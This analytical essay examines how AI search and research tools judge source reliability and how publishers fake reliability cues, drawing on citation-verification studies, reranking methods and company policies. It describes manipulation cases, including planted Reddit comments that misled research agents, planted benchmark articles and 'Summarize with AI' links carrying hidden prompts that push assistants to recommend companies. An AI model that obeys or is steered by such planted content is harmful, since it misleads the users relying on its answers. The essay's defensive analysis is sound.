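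A site's reputation reflects its typical page and the people who watch over it. Triedman told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that language models "export their trust" to the moderators of sites like Reddit and Wikipedia, who are under growing strain. Moderators also miss fakes written without AI. One editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and no one noticed for more than a decade.

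### Reliability terms in ranking

A developer could still accept user-generated pages but rank them lower. The method in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which multiplies similarity by a reliability prior, would do this:

$$\text{score}(q, d) = \text{sim}(q, d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

Here *q* is the question, *d* is the document and λ(*s*<sub>d</sub>) is the prior for the document's source type. The researchers chose the priors themselves: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated pages, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A false AI-generated page therefore has to match the question more than three times as closely as a peer-reviewed paper to rank above it.

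The test used 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading, and ten questions. The share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share that were misleading fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and on two questions it doubled from 0.20 to 0.40. This is a poor result, because every misleading document was accurately labeled as AI-generated or user-generated. The most likely explanation is that such a small collection has too few good documents on each topic to fill the top five. Ten questions are too few to draw much of a conclusion about larger collections.

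When the researchers gave misleading documents the labels of better sources, the method had more trouble keeping them out. So the formula mostly moves the problem to whoever assigns the labels. Even a real web address doesn't always identify the type of source, since a newspaper's site may show staff reports and readers' comments on the same page. Labels would have to apply to each passage and its author rather than to the whole site.

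### Knowing who wrote it

Sites could require authors to prove who they are, or at least that they are human. Reddit told 404 Media that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify their humanity. Triedman mentioned biometric checks as a possibility, without recommending them, and noted that stricter measures are more disruptive. For published documents, a digital signature can show that a text came from the holder of a particular cryptographic key and that nobody has altered it since. Forging a signature without stealing the key is extremely difficult, so signatures are the hardest to fake of the cues considered here.

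A signature, like the padlock in a browser, doesn't show whether the signer is honest, and proof of humanity doesn't stop a company from paying a human to write posts. The moderator of a Reddit group about biohacking showed 404 Media a post in which a supposedly ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After people had replied, the user added a link to the app. The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and that bots wrote some of the comments. A humanity check might have caught any bots, but the person who started the thread could have passed.

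Verification would help more by making other cues harder to fake. An author who can't easily get a new identity risks their record by publishing even one paid falsehood. And if six sites have the same verified owner, a reader can count them as one source. But verification would burden honest people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee describing a product fault or a patient writing about a treatment.

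## Can a model check what a cue claims?

A model can test some cues instead of weighing them, and references are the main example. Once a model opens them, a manipulator needs a real source behind each one, while an honest publisher already has the sources. Checking therefore makes references harder for a manipulator to provide than for an honest publisher, as Spence's theory requires. How much harder depends on how thoroughly the model checks.

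| What the model checks | What a manipulator must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Whether the source exists | Cite any real page |
| Whether it supports the sentence | Find or publish a page that states the falsehood |
| Whether it is itself reliable | Get the falsehood onto a site the model trusts |
| Whether anyone independent agrees | Get it onto a second trusted site with a different owner |

To check the aspartame passage from Medical News Today, a model would look for the observational study, see whether it reports a 13% higher risk among heavy users, consider who ran and funded it, and look for results from other research groups.

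Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers check the citations that models put in their own answers. Checking the references on somebody else's page requires the same central judgement, so these studies also indicate how well a model could do it.

### Sources that don't exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten AI tools cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the tool, 3% to 13% of the addresses didn't open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed.

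The researchers wrote a checking tool in 83 lines of Python. It requests each page and, if the server reports the page missing, looks for an archived copy. If there is a copy, the page has gone offline; otherwise, it was probably made up. A model that checks other people's references needs to tell these cases apart, because an honest article from ten years ago will have many dead links.

Three models then used the tool to correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still didn't open. The check is easy to run and works well for a competent model, but a manipulator can easily get past it by citing a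 real paper on another subject.

### Sources that don't support the sentence

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports, then used a model to compare each sentence with the source it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links opened and at least 80% of the sources were on the right topic. The share of sources that supported the sentence citing them ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. This share fell when models searched more. GPT-5.4's dropped from 79% with at most two tool uses to 17% with up to 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 80% to 58%.

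Some of these failures may come from the scoring. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though the citation may have been for only some of them.

The largest study of such failures is *Verified Misguidance* by Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026). They asked ten models from five companies 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to personal finance. In 30.6% of the 761,495 pairs of a sentence and its cited source that they could evaluate, the sentence distorted the source or attributed to it something it didn't contain. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. A model did the scoring here too, but it agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200.

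Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of them with deliberate errors. One claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The models' F1 scores for judging whether the source supported the claim ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. A model would score 0.75 if, for example, a quarter of the citations it accepted were bad and it rejected a quarter of the good ones. The test was hard because only 18.4% of the claims had real support. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest and cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.71. The difference in their scores was within the margin of error, so a developer may not need an expensive model to check citations.

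*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that automated checkers tend to agree on which citations have support but not on which ones to flag. The measured failure rate therefore depends on the checker, so the figures from Onweller's and Seo's teams shouldn't be compared.

### Checking one source at a time

A model may be able to detect a fake cue and still be influenced by it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source backed its figure with a confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lies, that was impossibly narrow for its sample size. When the models reviewed that source alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the chat, the impossible statistics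 added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did.

In one case, most sources put retention at about 82%, but an analyst put it at 49%, with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval looked suspicious, then estimated retention at 52–55%.

Prompts to verify the numbers helped some models. On a scale from 0 (the estimate matches the other sources) to 1 (it matches the dissenter), such a prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley describe the effect of their prompts as blanket scepticism, which seems too strong for this model but fits others better. Two open models relied slightly more on the impossible statistics when the prompt listed exactly what to check.

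The results suggest checking each source on its own, in a separate step before the model compares them. The checker would need narrow questions, because when the researchers asked for a general statistical review, all six models also criticised every valid claim.

### Leaving the page

A page can cite good sources accurately and still mislead. Wineburg and McGrew (2017, *Lateral Reading*) studied how people handle such pages by asking ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students to evaluate live websites while thinking aloud.

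In one task, participants compared two articles on bullying, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and one from the American College of Pediatricians, the small conservative group in Levy's examples. The College's article had an abstract, a doctor's name and ten references. In another task, participants assessed minimumwage.com, which describes itself as a project of a nonprofit research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute. A third task in the table was to find out who had paid for a lawsuit.

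| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds before leaving the College's first page (those who left) | 32 | 88 | 100 |
| Judgement of the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judgement of the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Judgement of minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Identifying who paid for the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

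The fact-checkers opened new browser tabs and searched for what others had written about the organisation, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One left the College's page after eight seconds, read its Wikipedia entry and the start of the article, and had an accurate view of the whole site in under two minutes. Most of the historians and students read down the page instead, and 60% of the students judged the College the more reliable of the two.

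Seven of the ten historians commented on the College's references, mostly as a reason to trust it. Six of those references were articles in refereed journals, so confirming that they existed would have made the College look better.

The study is small, and its scoring favors lateral reading. Participants got full marks for finding the firm behind minimumwage.com, whether or not the site's article was right about wages in Denmark. The fact-checkers also started out knowing a lot about which outlets to trust, and lateral reading wouldn't work without that knowledge.

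Even so, the study is a strong argument against checklists. Many schools and libraries teach students to ask 10 to 30 questions about a page, such as whether it names an author and whether its address ends in .org. Wineburg and McGrew argue that these questions draw attention to the features easiest to manipulate and may make students easier to fool. A developer who tells a model to look for an author, a date and references gives it the same kind of checklist. Telling the model to search for the organisation's name would probably work better.

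Seo and colleagues' measure of unsuitable sources has a similar weakness. It depends on the subject and the type of publisher, and draws partly on a checklist called the CRAAP test, so a nurse's accurate blog would count as unsuitable for a medical question. By this measure, 27.1% of the citations came from unsuitable sources. The measure is still useful for comparing models. GPT-5 seldom cited unsuitable sources (8.0%) but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time, while Claude Haiku misrepresented them 12.3% of the time and cited unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. Checking whether a source supports a sentence therefore doesn't replace checking whether the source is suitable.

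### Can models read laterally?

An early attempt to automate this was by Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*. A background check is a short summary of who owns a news source, who funds it, which way it leans and whether fact-checkers have caught it out. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 of them from the volunteer-run site Media Bias/Fact Check and had models write their own versions. GPT-3.5 reproduced 22.7% of the facts in the originals from memory and 26.1% with Google searches. (The scoring was noisy, and even the originals scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves.)

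These thin summaries still helped. GPT-4 answered questions from one of two conflicting web pages, with or without a background check on the page's source. In 220 comparisons, eleven researchers preferred the answer with the check 165 times and the answer without it 26 times. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading. The study didn't measure whether those answers were more accurate.

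Models that can search don't necessarily cross-check without being asked. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested six models on 15,476 articles from 77 invented websites. Several articles supported each true answer, and usually only one planted article supported the false answer. When the planted article came first in the search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and its average number of tool uses rose only from 6.45 to 6.61. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the planted article and 93% with it, although this was a small sample from one of the study's four invented worlds. All six models came out in 2025 or earlier, and their instructions didn't ask them to corroborate anything, so a current model with a checking routine may do much better.

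### Checking sources in advance

A service can also check its sources once, before anyone asks a question. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* tested this on a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers.

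The web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time and the vetted ones 48.5%. But reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually as untrustworthy. They flagged sources in 6% of the vetted answers, always as out of date, the only objection the form allowed for those answers. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 87% of the vetted ones publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web ones. So vetting produced better answers when the vetted articles covered the question, but those articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often had nothing on the current debate.

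The model's instructions for web search included a list of trusted sites, but in a separate test the list raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. To keep a model within vetted sources, a developer apparently has to restrict the search itself.

Reading the answers more carefully wouldn't have revealed most of the bad sources. Web answers with flagged sources were not significantly worse on fluency, scope or invented content. But reviewers judged fewer of them publishable (47%, compared with 81% of the other web answers). Most flags came from a single reviewer, so another panel might have flagged different sources.

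### When a check is worth its cost

A model can't check everything. ChatGPT retrieved about 23 main pages per answer in Jiang and colleagues' test, and if each had 20 references, there would be 460 sources to open before following up any of *their* references. A simple rule is to check when

$$pH > v$$

where *p* is the chance that the references are fake, *H* is the harm of the wrong answer that would result and *v* is the cost of checking.

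In the earlier figures, 40.8 of every 100 tulip pages have references and publishers faked 0.8 of those, so *p* is about 2%. Of every 100 supplement pages, 64 have references and 24 of those are fake, so *p* is 37.5%. Suppose a check costs 5 cents, and a wrong answer does $1 of harm for tulips and $50 for the supplement. Without a check, the expected harm is about 2 cents for tulips and $18.75 for the supplement, so the model should check only the supplement page.

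The rule assumes that a check catches every fake and that every fake would have changed the answer. If the check catches three fakes in four and only half of them would have changed the answer, the benefit for the supplement falls to about $7, still far more than 5 cents. A model could save effort by checking only the references behind claims that the answer depends on.

### How often to check if the aim is deterrence

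Checks also affect publishers who expect them. Suppose that a manipulator gains *G* if a fake succeeds, pays a penalty *P* if a model catches it, and spends *c* on making it. If models check a share *q* of pages, faking doesn't pay when

$$(1-q)G - qP - c < 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{G-c}{G+P}$$

With *G* = 10, *P* = 20 and *c* = 1, the threshold checking rate is 9/30, or 0.3. The manipulator expects to gain 8 − 4 − 1 = 3 at a rate of 0.2 and to lose 3 at a rate of 0.4. Models can therefore deter this manipulator while leaving most pages unchecked.

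Even if chatbots reduce the cost of faking, *c*, to zero, the threshold rises only to 0.33. The penalty matters much more, because without one the threshold is 0.9. Deterrence therefore works best against publishers who can't escape the penalty by starting again under a new name.

Models need to check more pages when checks miss some fakes. If a check catches three fakes in four, they need to check 40% of pages instead of 30%. If it catches fewer than three in ten, even checking every page won't be enough. Checks can also hurt honest publishers. If a checker wrongly rejects a quarter of good pages and models check 40% of pages, an honest publisher expects to lose 0.4 × 0.25 × 20, or 2. Because checkers disagree about which citations lack support, it seems wiser to penalize only clear cases, such as several references to papers that never existed.

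The two rules can conflict. If models never check tulip pages because each check costs more than it saves, publishers can fake references on those pages without risk. Deterring them would take occasional random checks that cost more than they save. A small provider would pay for those checks while its competitors shared the benefit, as with the restrained weights in Frankel and Kartik's model.

### What a check can't settle

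A manipulator can publish the source as well as the page that cites it. A reader who followed minimumwage.com to the institute behind it would have found a second respectable-looking site from the same firm. When one historian tried to look into the site, a badly worded search returned a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. A model can be misled in the same way, so agreement from another site helps only if that site is independent. Schlichtkrull concedes that each background check also relies on sources that may need checking themselves, so a model has to stop at sources it already has good grounds to trust.

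Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors can also stop a model from checking a reference. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the distinct addresses that their models cited. In Rao and colleagues' larger test, servers refused access to between 6.6% and 17.0% of addresses, depending on the model, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. The researchers opened a sample of the refused pages in a real browser and found that 99.7% existed. A model that distrusts every reference it can't open will therefore penalise pages for citing journals, and a manipulator can cite a paywalled article knowing that few models will get past the abstract.

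In a data void, a model may find no independent source however long it searches. The honest response is to tell the user so. In the Icelandic test, 70% of the answers based on vetted articles included a statement that the material was insufficient. The scoring usually counted these as failures to answer, although the researchers consider them close to what a public service should give. Developers who reward models only for answering would train them to use a planted page instead.

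## What rules apply now, and who should set the weights?

How a model handles a suspicious page depends largely on what its developer trained it to do. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave, and Google publishes rules for the pages in its search results. All three prohibit some kinds of manipulation, but none of the rules described here specifies how much a reference list or a neutral tone should count.

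### Anthropic: judgement instead of a checklist

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, calls for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". This is its most relevant line on retrieved text, but it doesn't specify which cues Claude should use to recognise such websites. Within days, MRC Free Speech America (2026), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, objected that the constitution does little to explain how Claude identifies disinformation or judges a site's reliability, and called this a possible risk to free speech.

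Anthropic avoids checklists because it wants Claude to weigh things up as an experienced professional would, including in situations that no rule covers. If it published a checklist of reliability cues, manipulators could use it to decide what to add to their pages. The drawback is that nobody outside Anthropic can look up how much a .gov address counts, or object to it. Anthropic can also give Claude more specific guidelines. Yuval Shany, in an article from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, criticises the constitution's account of those guidelines as brief and abstract, and finds it unclear where they come from or which take precedence.

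Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's answers may not always follow the constitution. Outsiders can learn how much weight Claude actually gives each cue only by running experiments like the ones that swap source names.

### OpenAI: who may give orders

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is much more specific, but about instructions. It gives the most authority to OpenAI's own rules, then to instructions from developers who build on its models, and then to those from users. Text that a search tool returns has no authority of its own, so the model should ignore an order on a web page to "always recommend this restaurant" unless somebody with authority has told it to follow the page, as when a user asks it to carry out the steps in an online manual.

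OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document is now organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

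For instructions, this means ignoring every cue that is easy to fake. That can work because OpenAI can rely instead on roles such as "user" or "tool", which the application, not the author of the text, assigns to each message. A manipulator can write a page that looks like an official OpenAI notice, but the application will still label it as tool output.

A message's role doesn't help a model decide which claims to believe, because a Reuters report and a page from a link farm both arrive as tool output. The model can ignore instructions in its search results, but it can't ignore the claims, since it ran the search to find them. A rule about instructions wouldn't have stopped the planted comments that fooled research agents, because those comments praised an invented restaurant without telling anyone to recommend it.

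The new version also has a subsection on considering context carefully. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this subsection explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's idea of what a person wants, which is a different question from which page to trust. The same summary says honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, which supports the earlier suggestion that a model shouldn't imply it has read a study it hasn't opened. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade publication KIberblick, notes that OpenAI still says its models don't fully reflect the document.

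### Google: spam in AI answers

Google's spam policies are the most detailed of the three. Since 15 May 2026, they have explicitly covered attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). Google presented the change as a clarification. The policies don't apply to answers from ChatGPT or other companies' tools.

Many of the practices that Google forbids are ways of faking cues that are otherwise harder to fake, such as links and a domain's reputation. Publishers may not buy links to raise their ranking, mass-produce pages that add nothing for readers, or take over an expired domain to exploit its reputation, as when a seller of medical products uses a medical charity's former web address. Google's rules don't specifically cover most textual cues, such as invented references, made-up experts or a neutral tone, although Google reserves the right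 to act against any kind of spam.

The site reputation policy covers outside material that a site publishes mainly so that it can benefit from the site's ranking. Google normally presumes a page is about as good as the rest of its domain. When it suspects abuse, a person reviews the pages and considers whether their design and quality match the rest of the site, who claims authorship and whether the same text appears elsewhere. In one example, a business publication carries an article promoting a marketplace for CBD oils. The article has no named author or responsible editor, and its text is copied from the marketplace. Google would probably act against it. A news site's cooking section written by a named freelancer, with clear editorial responsibility, would probably be safe.

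Some of these factors are easy to fake. An advertiser who reads the policy can ask for the publisher's typeface and a byline. Google says that no single factor is necessary or sufficient, which helps, and an article with both will still look suspicious if it also appears on ten other sites.

The consequences depend on where the searcher is. Outside the European Economic Area, Google may take manual action against the pages, which can lower or remove them. Inside it, Google may treat the pages as separate from the main site and let them rank on their own merits. The publisher then stands to lose the borrowed reputation but faces no further penalty, which is a weak deterrent by the formula given earlier. The European version does less harm to publishers whom Google has misjudged. They can also ask for reconsideration, and eligible ones can take a dispute to mediation.

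Little is known about how well Google enforces the policies on AI answers. It relies on automated detection, with occasional human review, and the policies give no figures for how many attempts it catches. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* quotes Lily Ray, a search consultant at the agency Amsive, who called one tactic for influencing these answers "remarkably simple" and asked why Google's checks weren't filtering it out. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers*, cites a Cornell Tech paper as evidence that the policy is hard to enforce at the source. The Reddit experiments suggest one reason. If a planted 13-word comment sits in an otherwise honest thread, Google has to find it or demote the honest comments along with it.

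Google also publishes the guidelines its human raters use to judge search results. Google says their ratings help it evaluate its ranking systems and don't directly influence ranking. Publishers can therefore read Google's standard of quality without learning the weights.

### Choices that nobody outside can see

These rules address manipulation by publishers. In *Invisible Source Skew*, Klonick and DiResta (2026) worry more about ordinary product decisions inside AI companies, which can change what millions of people read without outsiders being able to see or contest the change.

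Their main evidence is what happened to Reddit. Promptwatch, an analytics company, estimated that Reddit received 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations between 18 July and 7 August 2026. On 8 August, ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into separate searches, and Reddit's share began to fall. It averaged 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, a drop of 86%. Reddit's share had fallen similarly in September 2025, from about 10% to about 2%. Outside analysts spent weeks trying to explain that earlier fall, and a leading explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. Semrush, another analytics company, doubted that this alone explained the fall and suggested that OpenAI might also have rebalanced its sources.

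This is good evidence that a major source can nearly disappear from citations without notice, but weaker evidence of harm. Planted Reddit comments have fooled AI agents, so a tool that cites Reddit less may be harder to manipulate, and worse at finding somebody who has actually cancelled a subscription. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company intended either effect. Reddit's licensing deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth $60–70 million, evidently doesn't guarantee it citations.

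Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, could mislead AI tools without anyone faking anything. As of August 2026, it appeared not to have updated an article since 24 April, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review. One analysis nevertheless estimated that it had received about 356,000 citations across AI systems. It still looked like a maintained reference work after the maintenance stopped, so tools that relied on its appearance would have missed the change. Klonick and DiResta contrast it with Wikipedia, where anyone can see and dispute every edit.

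Klonick and DiResta's third case is about training data. Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails, with a $10 million bid. The sale wasn't final when they wrote, and the case has less to do with how a model chooses between retrieved pages. They diagnose the problem but don't propose specific remedies.

### Disclosure, audits and labels

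Wen and colleagues propose remedies. They share the worry about concentration and describe a mechanism for it. A search step typically passes a fixed number of top-scoring pages to the model. Suppose it passes on five, and the fifth and sixth pages score 0.71 and 0.70. A trivial edit to a page, or a small change by the company, can swap them, and the model no longer sees the page that was fifth. If millions of people use the same tool, they all lose that page at once.

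They also tested how much wording matters, using 30 pairs of equivalent questions and seven models from OpenAI and Google. For the Gemini models, rephrasing the question changed the set of cited domains in every pair. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs, since Jiang and colleagues saw ChatGPT retrieve different pages when they repeated the same question.

Wen and colleagues want AI search tools to have a panel explaining why an answer relies on its sources, and a button that shows alternative evidence. They want regulators to require companies to disclose in broad terms which sources are eligible, how the tool filters them and how it picks citations. They argue that letting users check an answer's citations isn't enough, because users see only the pages that passed the filter and can't ask why others didn't.

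Wen and colleagues propose audits that they estimate would cost $50 to $300. An auditor would put a fixed set of questions to several tools every day for two weeks, then weekly, and record which sources the tools cite. Such audits would also reduce what Wen and colleagues call blind spots in research. Of the five academic studies they compare, four tested optimization offline, while companies that sell it monitor live tools continuously. The Reddit figures, for example, came from an analytics company, not a university or a regulator. An audit would show that a source had disappeared, but not why.

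A larger problem with the proposal to label commercial influence is that the labels would miss publishers who hide it. To avoid false alarms, Wen and colleagues would show a label only when there is a clear signal, such as an affiliate link or the tag that marks a link as sponsored. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cited pages have a commercial motive and 80 of those carry such a signal. The label would correctly mark nearly all of the 80 and miss the other 120. If the label also makes readers trust a page less, publishers of the 80 have a reason to remove the signal. Wen and colleagues accept that labels can backfire and suggest first testing them with a note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim wrong. They also want platforms to demote sources that hide such ties. That penalty seems essential, and Google already has a version of it, since it permits paid links only if the publisher tags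 them.

Wen and colleagues answer another objection, that better filtering will make disclosure unnecessary. They argue that much commercial text is accurate and breaks no rule, so a filter for falsehoods would let it through and readers still wouldn't know who had paid for it.

### Company, user or public list

Somebody has to decide how much each cue counts. For example, a hypothetical year-old website in Icelandic might report on plans for a town's harbour. Few other sites link to it, and there are few Icelandic websites that could.

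If the company sets the weights, the harbour site will probably do badly by default, because models favour established names and link-based scores favour sites with many links. The company could correct for this on local questions, but the site's editor wouldn't know whether it had. The company would also control political balance. Khan and colleagues' test with swapped outlet names showed that models' preferences for certain outlets have political effects, even if nobody intended them. If the weights are unpublished, neither critics who suspect bias nor a company that denies it has much evidence to offer. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue, but outsiders would need audits to check this.

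The main advantages of company control are speed and scale. A company can respond to a new trick within days without announcing what it changed, though the secrecy may not last. A large company also has the most to gain from giving little weight to cues that are easy to fake, whereas a small provider bears the drawbacks alone.

Users could set the weights themselves, for example by excluding forums or adding the harbour site to a list of trusted sources. OpenAI already lets users direct its models within limits that it and developers set. The setting would have to control the search itself, because listing trusted sites in the model's instructions had little effect in the University of Iceland's test. Such a setting would help the harbour site only with townspeople who already know it.

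User control takes the political choice away from the company, but people who trust unreliable outlets would get answers based on them. Levy's point about how people extend trust they already have applies fully here. Two neighbours could ask the same question about the minimum wage and get answers drawn from entirely different sources.

Manipulators would have no single rule to learn, but they could try to change the settings. Wen and colleagues mention a Microsoft report about "Summarize with AI" links that contained hidden prompts to make assistants recommend particular companies. If such a prompt reaches the model as part of the user's own message, it carries the user's authority, and an assistant that remembers preferences might keep obeying it.

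With a published list of accepted sources, by contrast, the harbour site's editor could see that the site was missing and apply to join, if somebody who reads Icelandic was there to judge the application. Until it was accepted, the site would be shut out completely, not just ranked low. Coverage would also suffer, as it did with the vetted collection in the Icelandic test. Political disputes would become more concrete, since critics could name the outlets they wanted added or removed. That makes the list accountable, but it also puts pressure on its keepers to balance the entries by party instead of choosing them for accuracy.

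Publishing a rule helps manipulators more when the cue is easy to fake. If a tool announces that it rewards pages with ten references, many such pages will appear, but announcing that it trusts a certain medical journal doesn't get anyone into the journal. A list of trusted hosts is therefore safer to publish than a list of textual features. It still shows manipulators which domains to buy when they expire and which sites to approach with paid articles, so the keeper of the list would need rules like Google's and people to enforce them.

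A company could combine these options by publishing which sources are eligible, keeping the exact weights secret and letting users adjust the result. Most people would probably never change the settings, so the company's default would still determine most answers. Somebody who mainly fears planted falsehoods has reason to accept that, because a company can change its defaults quickly and without announcing it. Somebody who mainly fears the company would object to those unannounced changes, and may prefer a public list even though it has gaps and is easier to game.
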